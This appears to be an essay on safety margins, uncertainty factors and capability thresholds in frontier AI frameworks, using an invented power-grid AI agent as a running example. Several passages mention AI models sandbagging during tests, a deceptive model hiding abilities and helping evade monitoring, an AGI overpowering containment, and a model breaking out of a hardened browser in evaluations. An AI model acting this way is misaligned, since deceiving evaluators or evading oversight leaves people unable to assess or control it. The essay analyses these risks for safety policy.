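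In October 2026, EFSA kept the factor of 100 but did not endorse it as final. *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an international group re-examine the factor's basis and that EFSA investigate probabilistic methods. It also notes that a change would need international agreement because regulators everywhere use the factor. Because the factor is so hard to replace, its seventy years of use are only partly evidence that it works.

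We can't apply the factor of 100 directly to the grid example, because multiplying 2% by 100 gives 200%, which isn't a probability. Multiplying the odds by 100 instead gives a probability of 67%. Multiplying the odds by 10 gives 17%, and with that factor the board would approve only agents with an estimated risk of about 0.5% or less. Toxicologists can nearly always respond to a larger factor by permitting a smaller dose. The grid company has fewer such options, although it could start by letting the agent control one small power station.

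No past results support any particular widening factor for AI agents, either. A regulator could still adopt one to prevent manipulation, just as it could fix a reference class in advance, but it would need to review the rule as soon as real results came in.

### How much a wider range raises the average

All these methods can raise the average, even when the median stays put, and for a lognormal distribution an analyst can calculate by how much. Engineers describe the width with an error factor, EF, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. The ratio between the average and the median is:

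mean / median = exp((ln EF / 1.645)² / 2)

| EF | Mean divided by median | Average if the median is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 5.3% |
| 30 | 8.5 | 17% |

With a median of 2%, the average exceeds the board's limit once EF is above about 9.3, which puts the top of the 90% range near 19%. At EF 30, the lognormal is a poor choice for a probability because it gives some weight to values above 100%, but the pattern is the same on the log-odds scale.

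The average is the right number for a board that has to decide before it finds out more. In the earlier example, there is a 90% chance that the experts are right and the risk is 2%, and a 10% chance that the risk is 20%, so the average is 3.8%. If a thousand companies faced this uncertainty, and their experts were right or wrong independently of one another, about 38 would have a major outage in the first year. An insurer using the median of 2% would expect only 20.

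### The argument for the median

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) argues that "means are misleading" when a risk depends on several uncertain steps. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps that would lead from the invention of AGI to a catastrophe in which humanity loses control of it. One step is that the AGI gains enough power to overcome everyone who tries to contain it. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%.

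Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations, and the geometric mean was 1.6%. The results are often this low because a single low answer makes the whole product low. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and the sixth step can't raise that even if its answer is 100%. Bates concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

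The calculation is sound, but it doesn't show that the chance of catastrophe is 1.6%. About 5% of the simulations had a risk of 50% or more, and the average across all simulations was still roughly 15%. Drawing answers at random doesn't lower the average, because with independent steps the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Bates describes the same trade-off and notes that people can dispute whether 1.6% would make fair betting odds. It would not be fair for anyone who must accept or refuse the risk without learning which world they are in.

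The distribution becomes useful when people can learn more before they act. If the true risk is probably either below 3% or very high, someone who plans for a 15% risk may be preparing for an unlikely case. Bates therefore recommends spending more on finding out which it is, especially on whether people could contain a system that had gone wrong.

Bates names several weaknesses in the numbers. The method fails if the steps are related, and they probably are, since if AI is hard to align, it may also be hard to contain. The survey answers may not reflect reality, and only one model of the steps was available. Picking a different person's answer for each step also creates combinations that nobody believes, such as a pessimist's view of alignment with an optimist's view of containment. SaferAI avoided this in its ransomware study by drawing every factor from the same expert.

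The average has its own weakness because it depends heavily on the part of the distribution that people know least about. Changing EF from 10 to 30 multiplies the average by more than three, and no grid engineer could say with confidence which value is right. A board that relies on the average should therefore have the analyst choose the widening method before calculating the result, and should also look at the median and the range.

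### Describing ignorance without probabilities

A probability of 2% may come from a great deal of evidence or from almost none. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single number hides this difference, and that ignorance matters more than chance for AI catastrophes. Lohn would add two measures from evidence theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

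In Lohn's example, a player has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so Plausibility is 4/6. A player who assumes that the hidden sides are like the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the three unseen sides and would disappear if the player saw them.

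An expert can express the same thing in three numbers that add up to 1: the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe (*C*), the strength of the evidence against it (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and the probability is *C* / (*C* + *N*). The grid agent's 2% probability could then come with either low or high ignorance.

| Grid agent (invented numbers) | *C* | *N* | *I* | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
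|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much evidence | 0.019 | 0.931 | 0.05 | 1.9% | 6.9% | 2% |
| Little evidence | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1% | 51% | 2% |

This calculation can also show what people disagree about. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%, and disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much is unknown. The study didn't measure ignorance, so this is only a possibility.

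Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose one expert's *C* is 0.15 and another's is 0.20. If they assign the remaining 0.85 and 0.80 to ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.32, higher than either expert's own value because each adds independent evidence. If they treat those remainders as evidence against catastrophe, the conflict between them is 0.29, and the result depends on how the analyst handles it.

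Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what is left, so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Both rules assume that the experts have separate evidence. If the experts have read the same reports, Lohn would use a third method that produces a compromise between their views, much as an average does.

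Dempster's rule can go badly wrong when experts disagree sharply, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. Suppose one engineer is 99% sure that software caused an outage and gives 1% to a loose cable, while another is 99% sure that lightning caused it and also gives 1% to the cable. The cable is the only cause both engineers consider possible, so the rule assigns it 100%. Yager's rule instead assigns almost all the weight to ignorance, which is safer but offers little help in finding the fault.

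Lohn acknowledges that having several rules that give different and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. Experts' answers about Belief could also be less accurate than their probability estimates, because they have had more practice with probabilities, and there have been too few catastrophes to check this. Lohn mainly aims for clearer communication rather than greater accuracy.

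The grid company's biggest difficulty is making the decision. In the row with little evidence, Belief is below the 5% limit and Plausibility is far above it, and the theory doesn't determine which one the board should use. Because people know least about new systems, the board would reject almost all of them if it required a low Plausibility, and approve almost all of them if it required only a low Belief. The board would need a rule for acting under ignorance, and it would have much the same problem with a probability range.

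Lohn suggests still asking for the probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The company could put both questions to its five experts in an afternoon. The engineers might have test results for the protective equipment, while the testers' 3.5% might reflect only how little they know about storms. The company would then know to show the testers the equipment results before paying for another round of estimates.

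## Safety margins written into frontier AI frameworks

A safety margin gives the grid company's board a rule to follow, whereas a wider range leaves it with a probability to interpret. The company decides what level of ability would be dangerous, sets a trigger below that level, and promises to act if a test result reaches the trigger. The tester only has to compare the result with the trigger, and nobody has to state how likely the danger is. The more doubt there is about the test and what may happen after it, the further below the dangerous level the trigger should be.

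### Calculating a margin

Suppose the grid company worries that criminals could use AI to hijack its agent. Its security staff think a hijacking would take a skilled person about 40 hours, so they would consider an AI dangerous if it could usually complete an attack of that length. Every three months they test the AI models that criminals could obtain. The length of attack these models can complete doubles every four months. After a test, people may also build better tools for an existing model, which multiplies its ability by another 1.5. (All these numbers are invented.)

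Between two tests, ability grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or 1.68. Multiplying that by 1.5 gives 2.5. A model that can complete a 16-hour attack today could therefore complete a 40-hour attack just before the next test, so the company has to act at about 40% of the dangerous level. In general:

trigger = dangerous level / (2^(*t*/*d*) × *e*)

Here *t* is the time between tests, *d* is the doubling time and *e* is the gain from later tools. If the company needs time to strengthen its defences, it should add that time to *t*.

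| Grid example (invented numbers) | Total growth | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every 3 months, ability doubles every 4 | 2.5 | 16 hours (40%) |
| New defences take 2 months to install | 3.6 | 11 hours (28%) |
| Tests every 6 months | 4.2 | 9 hours (24%) |
| Ability doubles every 2 months | 4.2 | 9 hours (24%) |
| All three changes | 24 | 1.7 hours (4%) |

No probability appears in the formula, but the company has chosen one anyway. If four months and 1.5 are its best guesses, a model just below the 16-hour trigger has about an even chance of passing 40 hours before the next test. Suppose there is a 5% chance that ability doubles every two months or faster, and a 5% chance that better tools add a factor of 2.5 or more. To be 95% sure of acting in time, the company would need a trigger of about 8 hours if the two are independent, or 6 hours if they always go together. (This assumes that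 both growth factors are lognormal.)

If progress goes as expected, the extra caution means that a company with an 8-hour trigger pays for stronger defences about seven months before it needs them, rather than three months.

The calculation also needs a scale on which "40% of the dangerous level" is meaningful. Hours of human work are a tolerable scale, but the percentage of correct answers, which many tests of dangerous abilities report, is not, because a model that scores 40% isn't half as capable as one that scores 80%.

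### Anthropic's sixfold buffer and its replacements

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, measured ability in effective compute. A new model has four times the effective compute of an old one if it does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with four times the computing power in training. The gain may come from more chips or from better methods. Anthropic tested its models after every fourfold increase and every three months, and required a sixfold buffer between a model and the next capability threshold. Allowing for a fourfold increase between tests, the buffer left a factor of 1.5 for other errors.

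The numerical buffer stayed in the policy for 13 months. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, according to the policy's update log, Anthropic (2026). Its techniques couldn't give confident predictions, so staff had relied on observation and rough estimates. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, and one round had finished three days late. Anthropic judged that these problems had posed no more than a minimal risk, but noted that quantitative predictions may become necessary in future.

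A sixfold buffer that nobody can measure offers less protection than it seems to. Still, Anthropic could report that it had fallen short only because the buffer was a specific number. A similar lapse would be much harder to notice under a rule that requires an "adequate" distance.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) relied on argument. Staff tested a model fully when its effective compute had grown fourfold or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and tools had accumulated. Anthropic had found that the earlier three-month interval led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. A longer interval gives teams time to test well, but it needs a bigger margin. In the grid example, moving from three months to six lowers the trigger from 16 hours to 9.

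Staff then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely available techniques improved surprisingly fast. They left a safety margin in case someone stole the model or modified it in the following months, and informally forecast how much its test results would improve before the next round of testing. Anthropic said these effects were very difficult to estimate. If staff could not make the case, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This precautionary classification means that ignorance leads to stronger safeguards.

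For AI research, Anthropic used a simpler kind of margin. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic accepted that it was below the threshold for automating a researcher's work. A developer can use an early marker like this without a scale of ability if it has good reason to believe that models will manage the easier tasks first, and time to react once they do.

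Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains no numerical buffer or compute interval. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, mainly because the total risk also depends on its competitors. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. For a model that only its own staff use, Anthropic has 30 days to publish this analysis after deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

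The remaining margin is mostly in the standard of argument. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that its models won't cause particular catastrophes, though it does not promise to meet all of its industry-wide recommendations alone. Some thresholds are also worded cautiously. The threshold for misaligned AI applies once it is plausible that a model could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

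The threshold for automated research is harder to apply early. One way to reach it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double its previous rate, plausibly because of automation. Since an expectation is enough, the company can act before the acceleration happens. But Anthropic writes that this threshold has proved difficult to define, and that it may be sensible to add earlier ones that are easier to measure.

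### OpenAI's minimum estimates

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold its existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model it plans to release, much more capable agents for internal use only, and old models released in a new way, such as with downloadable parameters. The framework sets no fixed interval for these tests, so they depend on someone noticing that circumstances have changed.

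Most of OpenAI's safety margin comes from how it tests its models. Staff use the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses. They still treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find ways to get more out of it. For its automated tests, the company sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached a dangerous level. The framework doesn't give these scores or specify how far below that level they should be. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, weighs all the evidence and recommends what to do.

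A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI would either find a way to draw out the model's full ability or use a conservative upper bound on it. Adjusting the estimate upward is right, but the framework includes no method for calculating the bound. If a sandbagging model scores 30%, the upper bound could be anywhere above that, up to 100%.

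Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and recommends stronger protections against these than against known ones. OpenAI includes novelty in its thresholds for every kind of danger it tracks. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing kind of danger, while a "Critical" one creates a meaningful risk of a new kind "with no ready precedent". OpenAI requires safeguards for High models before release, and for Critical models during development. A threat without precedent therefore gets a stronger response, but OpenAI doesn't have to leave a wider safety margin for it. The novelty of the model itself doesn't affect either threshold.

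In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet European and Californian law. It says the company incorporates "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept a risk, but again gives no number. Its example is precautionary classification, in which OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

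The older document defines harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer one includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Yet the upper two levels for biological and chemical weapons are almost word for word the same in both. This could be because the same ability makes both small and large attacks possible. But if OpenAI had calculated the levels from an acceptable amount of harm, such a large change in the definition would probably have changed at least some of them.

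OpenAI relied on the 2025 framework when it announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its Astra model. Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting that framework.

### Google DeepMind's early alerts

Google DeepMind also started with specific numbers. In its first framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. This factor of six set the interval between tests, while Anthropic's set the safety margin before a model reached dangerous capabilities. With tests that far apart, Google DeepMind would need a safety buffer of at least sixfold to identify a model before it became dangerous, but the company promised only an "adequate" one.

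Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has neither number. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside Google, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has improved enough to undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risk. To decide this, staff look at each version's size, origin and general benchmark scores, and may run lighter danger tests.

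Google DeepMind's margin consists of "alert thresholds", which it sets "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. Like the grid company's 16-hour trigger, they are meant to catch a model that might reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind may lower an alert threshold or test more often if progress speeds up. This is close to the formula above, where a shorter doubling time calls for a lower trigger, but Google DeepMind doesn't publish either value.

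The company may also move an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if staff conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and its risk is acceptable. Sometimes that will be right, since a cautious threshold is meant to be crossed well before the critical level. But a company under pressure to release a model could also do this to remove an inconvenient warning. Outsiders could more easily distinguish the two cases if the company published the old threshold, the new one and the evidence for the change.

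Google DeepMind sees less need to allow for what others might get its models to do in AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into that research than it does. It can therefore also look at how much its own work has sped up. However, a model reaches one of the two critical levels only when it "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress well above historical rates. The acceleration has already happened by then, so any earlier warning has to come from the alert threshold.

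| Framework | What triggers a test or report | Where the margin is | Published number | Effect of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | Strength of the argument for safety | None | Extra analysis of much more capable models, and stronger recommended protections against novel weapons |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Any deployment that could plausibly reach a new threshold | Thorough testing, with results treated as a minimum | None | Safeguards during development for threats without precedent |
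| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | First outside release, or a material gain in ability | Alert thresholds just below critical levels | None | Faster progress can lower the alert or bring more tests |

None of the three developers commits to a wider margin for a model that works differently from its predecessors, though such a rule would be easy to write. When a model is trained in a new way, past experience is a poor guide to how much tools built later will add. The grid company could therefore replace its best guess of 1.5 with the cautious 2.5 until it has watched the new kind of model for a year. That would lower the trigger from 16 hours to about 9.5.

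### The three uncertainties in the EU code

The EU's code of practice contains the most detailed public list of what a margin should cover. Under its Measure 4.1, developers divide each systemic risk into tiers, which they must define in terms of what models can do and be able to measure. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Samwald and colleagues then require a margin that takes account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three things:

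- the sources of the risk, for example because a model's abilities improve after the assessment
- the assessment itself, for example because testers did not draw out the model's full ability, or because of the "historical accuracy of similar assessments"
- the safeguards, for example because someone gets around them or switches them off

The formula for the grid company covers most of the first item and part of the second. It doesn't cover the third, because defeating a safeguard doesn't make a model more capable. A developer would have to allow for that separately, perhaps by checking that the risk stays acceptable when one layer of protection fails. The three can also go wrong together. A model that is good at deception might hide its abilities during a test and later help someone evade the monitoring, so a developer that treats these failures as independent could set too small a margin.

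The phrase about historical accuracy matters most for new systems, because it calls for developers to learn from their past errors, as Shlyakhter did with physical measurements. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer looks back at 20 models and finds that outsiders later got more out of them than its own tests had, typically by a factor of 1.3 but in one case by a factor of 2. To cover about 95% of such errors, it would use 2 instead of the grid company's 1.5, which gives a trigger of about 12 hours. The estimate would rest on a single model, and the next model might be of a different kind, but others could check the record behind it.

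The code lists past accuracy only as an example, so a developer could argue for leaving it out. Samwald and colleagues also let the developer choose how big the margin is, whether to express it as a number, how to combine the three uncertainties, and how much risk is acceptable. The risk estimate can be a word such as "moderate". A developer that uses words throughout could comply with the code by setting a margin between "moderate" and "high", and nobody could calculate how much protection that provides.

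Before releasing a model, a developer must also send the AI Office details of its margins, its reasons for accepting the risk and the foreseeable conditions in which those reasons would no longer hold. The code requires the developer to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far, and allows it to give that estimate as a range or a probability distribution. The AI Office can therefore compare developers' margins and check their forecasts against what happened, which the public mostly can't do.

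The code's preamble invokes the precautionary principle for risks where the data aren't good enough for a complete assessment. From this, Samwald and colleagues conclude only that developers should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks. They don't ask for a larger margin when the data are worse, although the code's wording, "appropriate for the systemic risk", would allow the AI Office to expect one.

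### Writing the confidence into the rule

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, also recommend setting thresholds with enough margin to cover uncertainty about both the risk and the safeguards. They say developers should judge whether a model adds minimal or substantial risk by comparing it with a suitable base case, such as what people can already do without it. They also recommend mapping the likelihood of an intolerable outcome against its severity, and they prefer setting good thresholds soon to waiting for perfect ones.

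This is sensible advice, and mapping likelihood against severity would require a developer to state what it is trying to prevent. But "adequate", like the EU's "appropriate", doesn't specify how large the margin should be. One developer could follow the recommendation and use the 16-hour trigger, while another could follow it and use 6 hours.

A percentile trigger closes that gap by fixing how sure the developer must be and letting the evidence determine the distance. The grid company could promise to act as soon as there is more than a 5% chance that criminals' AI will pass 40 hours before the next test. With the figures above, that means acting at about 8 hours. If a new kind of model appeared and progress became harder to predict, the trigger would drop without anyone rewriting the rule. A fixed buffer, like Anthropic's sixfold one, can't adjust this way.

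The choice of percentile can matter a great deal when a developer's threshold depends on expected harm, as Anterola and colleagues propose. They put the yearly cost of cybercrime between $100 billion and $1 trillion, with a central figure of $500 billion. If a regulator wants to act before AI adds $100 billion a year, the threshold is a 20% increase at the central figure, 10% at the top of the range, and 100% at the bottom. A cautious regulator who plans for the 95th percentile would therefore act at half the percentage increase used by a regulator who relies on the central figure.

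Percentile triggers also have a weakness, because their result depends on the range someone supplies. Widening the five experts' range with *u* = 1 raised the estimated chance that the grid agent exceeds the board's limit from 13% to 25%. If the board refused any agent with more than a 20% chance of exceeding the limit, this agent would pass with the original range and fail with the wider one. A developer that wants to release a model therefore has an incentive to report a narrow range. The rule works only if someone else chooses the widening method or the developer's earlier ranges have proved accurate.

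### Whether thresholds claim too much

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, raises the more basic objection that frameworks built on capability tests imply more confidence than anyone can justify. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, then both at MIRI, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that a test can show a model has an ability but can't put an upper limit on what the model can do, because someone may find a better way to use it. They also argue that tests can't reliably predict the abilities of future models.

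*Declare and Justify* (2024), a companion paper by Barnett and Thiergart, lists assumptions behind any conclusion that a model is safe. The developer must have thought of all the important threats, chosen test tasks that represent those threats, and drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions. They want regulators to make developers state and defend them, and to halt development when the defence is inadequate.

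Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the levels in its framework. Suppose each such decision has a 5% chance of being wrong. After ten models, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 40%, if the mistakes are independent. A developer might defend 5%, or have good reason to think the figure is far lower, but none of the three frameworks includes an acceptable chance of error, so outsiders have no figure to examine.

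Developers have reasonable grounds to prefer capability thresholds to a limit on risk. They can measure a capability before anyone is harmed, and another team can repeat the test. A risk estimate also needs figures for how many people would attempt an attack and how well defences would hold, and cybersecurity experts disagree enormously about these figures. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the science is still developing and that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. If a company had to keep the risk of catastrophe below one in a million, it could probably find experts whose estimates met the limit.

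In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung found risk limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, using that to help set the capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions about models. This seems the best answer to both sides because it keeps the repeatable test but also makes the developer justify the level of the threshold. The three frameworks describe the kinds of harm they are meant to prevent but do not state an acceptable probability.

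Safety margins address part of MIRI's objection. If testers usually miss some of a model's ability, a large enough margin can make up for that, and precautionary classification covers cases where the tests are inconclusive. Neither helps much with a threat that nobody has listed. Google DeepMind sets each critical level at the minimum abilities a model would need along "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. If an unforeseen path needs only a tenth of that ability, a trigger at 40% of the critical level comes too late.

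An imperfect list of threats matters less when a model fails at simple steps that every plausible attack would need, because the developer can still be fairly sure that the model is below the threshold. That confidence has become harder to justify as models have become more capable. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like.

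Under MIRI's remedy, however, a strict regulator could stop nearly all frontier development, because no developer can prove that its list of threats is complete. MIRI would welcome that outcome, but anyone who sees large benefits in AI needs a way to tell weak justifications from adequate ones.

Scoring developers' forecasts would help with that. At each quarterly test, the grid company could write down a 90% range for the next result. After two years it would have eight results. If four fell outside their ranges, the company should conclude that its margin is too small, because a well-calibrated forecaster would miss four or more of the eight only about once in 200 times. AI developers could publish the same kind of record, which would also show the historical accuracy that the EU code mentions.

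## How developers have applied margins to new models

Since May 2025, AI developers have released several models without conclusive evidence of whether the models had crossed a capability threshold. In the best-known cases, the developers used precautionary classification, which means they chose safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold.

### Biological weapons in 2025

Anthropic applied a margin to Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The threshold for stronger protection was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons such as biological ones. In one trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Making a weapon takes much more than a good plan, so the trial didn't show that the model had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic could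 no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It added classifiers, which are automated filters that block dangerous answers, and more than 100 security measures to make the model harder to steal. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without this stronger protection.

In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer by itself. OpenAI classed a model as "High" capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company gave the agent this classification although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could provide such help. OpenAI used one automated check to pick out conversations about biology and a second to judge whether the answers were dangerous.

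Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August. The model had reached Google DeepMind's early alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, so the company added safeguards while it investigated whether the model had also reached the critical level.

All three developers had evidence about their models' knowledge, but none could observe an amateur making a weapon with a model's help, which is what the thresholds describe. They also didn't say how much doubt was enough to act on. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 2% chance that the model is over the threshold or a 40% chance, and a developer that acts at 2% keeps a much larger margin than one that waits until 40%.

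### OpenAI's "Critical" rating in 2026

OpenAI resolved a similar doubt about hacking much faster. Its framework rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, including in training.

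Better evidence followed within weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and used two previously unreported flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

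OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The UK institute's network tests in December supported the rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The doubt about biology has lasted much longer. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 15 months after the release of Opus 4, Anthropic was still only assuming, as a precaution, that its models could significantly help people make known kinds of biological or chemical weapon. This is probably mainly because testers can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer, but can't ask novices to make a real weapon. A developer that takes a precaution about biology should therefore expect to keep it in place for a long time.

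A developer also has to check that its safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers were missing from contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, but those conversations lacked the protection that classifying the models as dangerous was supposed to trigger.

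### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said the evidence about biological risk fell in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either.

Anthropic had supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work, to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. If ability doubles every four months, as the grid company assumes for hacking, the models tested in an eight-month trial will be a quarter as capable as the newest ones when it ends.

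This delay matters more for a reassuring result than for an alarming one. If an old model helped novices a great deal, a newer one would presumably help at least as much, but a newer model might help even if the old one didn't. Slow trials are therefore better evidence for a high classification than for lowering one.

The ambiguity also made it harder to persuade governments and competitors to act. Anthropic had hoped that the evidence would convince them once a model reached a threshold. The company could restrict its own models because it wasn't sure they were safe, but that uncertainty was a weak argument for restricting everyone's. This is roughly what we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about public justification.

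### What the new policy changed

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy keeps the existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever competitors do. It drops the implied promise to pause if the company couldn't keep risks acceptable. It also moves some stronger measures, such as security against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals alongside its risk reports.

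One reason for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Admitting it could bring very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The incentive does most harm when the evidence is ambiguous, because staff can then defend either answer. The new policy weakens the incentive by requiring less of Anthropic after a model crosses a threshold. For automated research, Anthropic now promises only to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. This makes it easier for the company to be honest that a model has crossed the threshold, but it also gives the public less protection once one has.

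Williams and Freund at first disliked the update, mainly because dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it. The old promise already had an escape clause, and they think it better to admit limits than to leave in place a promise the company won't follow. They value the risk reports, which cover some internal models and explain the company's decisions. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also worry that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

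The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin is harsher, listing the policy among several actions that make it hard to tell what Anthropic stands for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when the science is changing this fast, but a margin gives little protection if the people who want to release a model can also decide that the margin no longer applies.

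In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects every leading developer to reword a threshold, or find another way to ignore the result, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and probably to act anyway when an obviously dangerous model technically falls short. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, includes new wording for the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. Mowshowitz finds the research wording acceptable but the weapons wording too narrow, because it covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts.

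### METR's reviews of a "low" risk

In the August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Misaligned here means acting, or being disposed to act, in ways that people who understood the situation would find unethical or clearly objectionable. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The company expressed this adjustment for novelty in words, not numbers, so readers can't tell whether it doubled its estimate or multiplied it by ten.

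METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

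The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto it but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic could reply that it doesn't need to rule out misalignment if its models couldn't cause a catastrophe anyway. That is a good argument for a particular model on a particular date, but the estimate can rise quickly when ability improves. With invented numbers, suppose a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, enough ability, and a failure of the safeguards:

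| Reason the risk is low (invented numbers) | Misaligned | Able | Safeguards fail | Risk | Risk if the next model is certainly able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited ability | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Good alignment | 0.4% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

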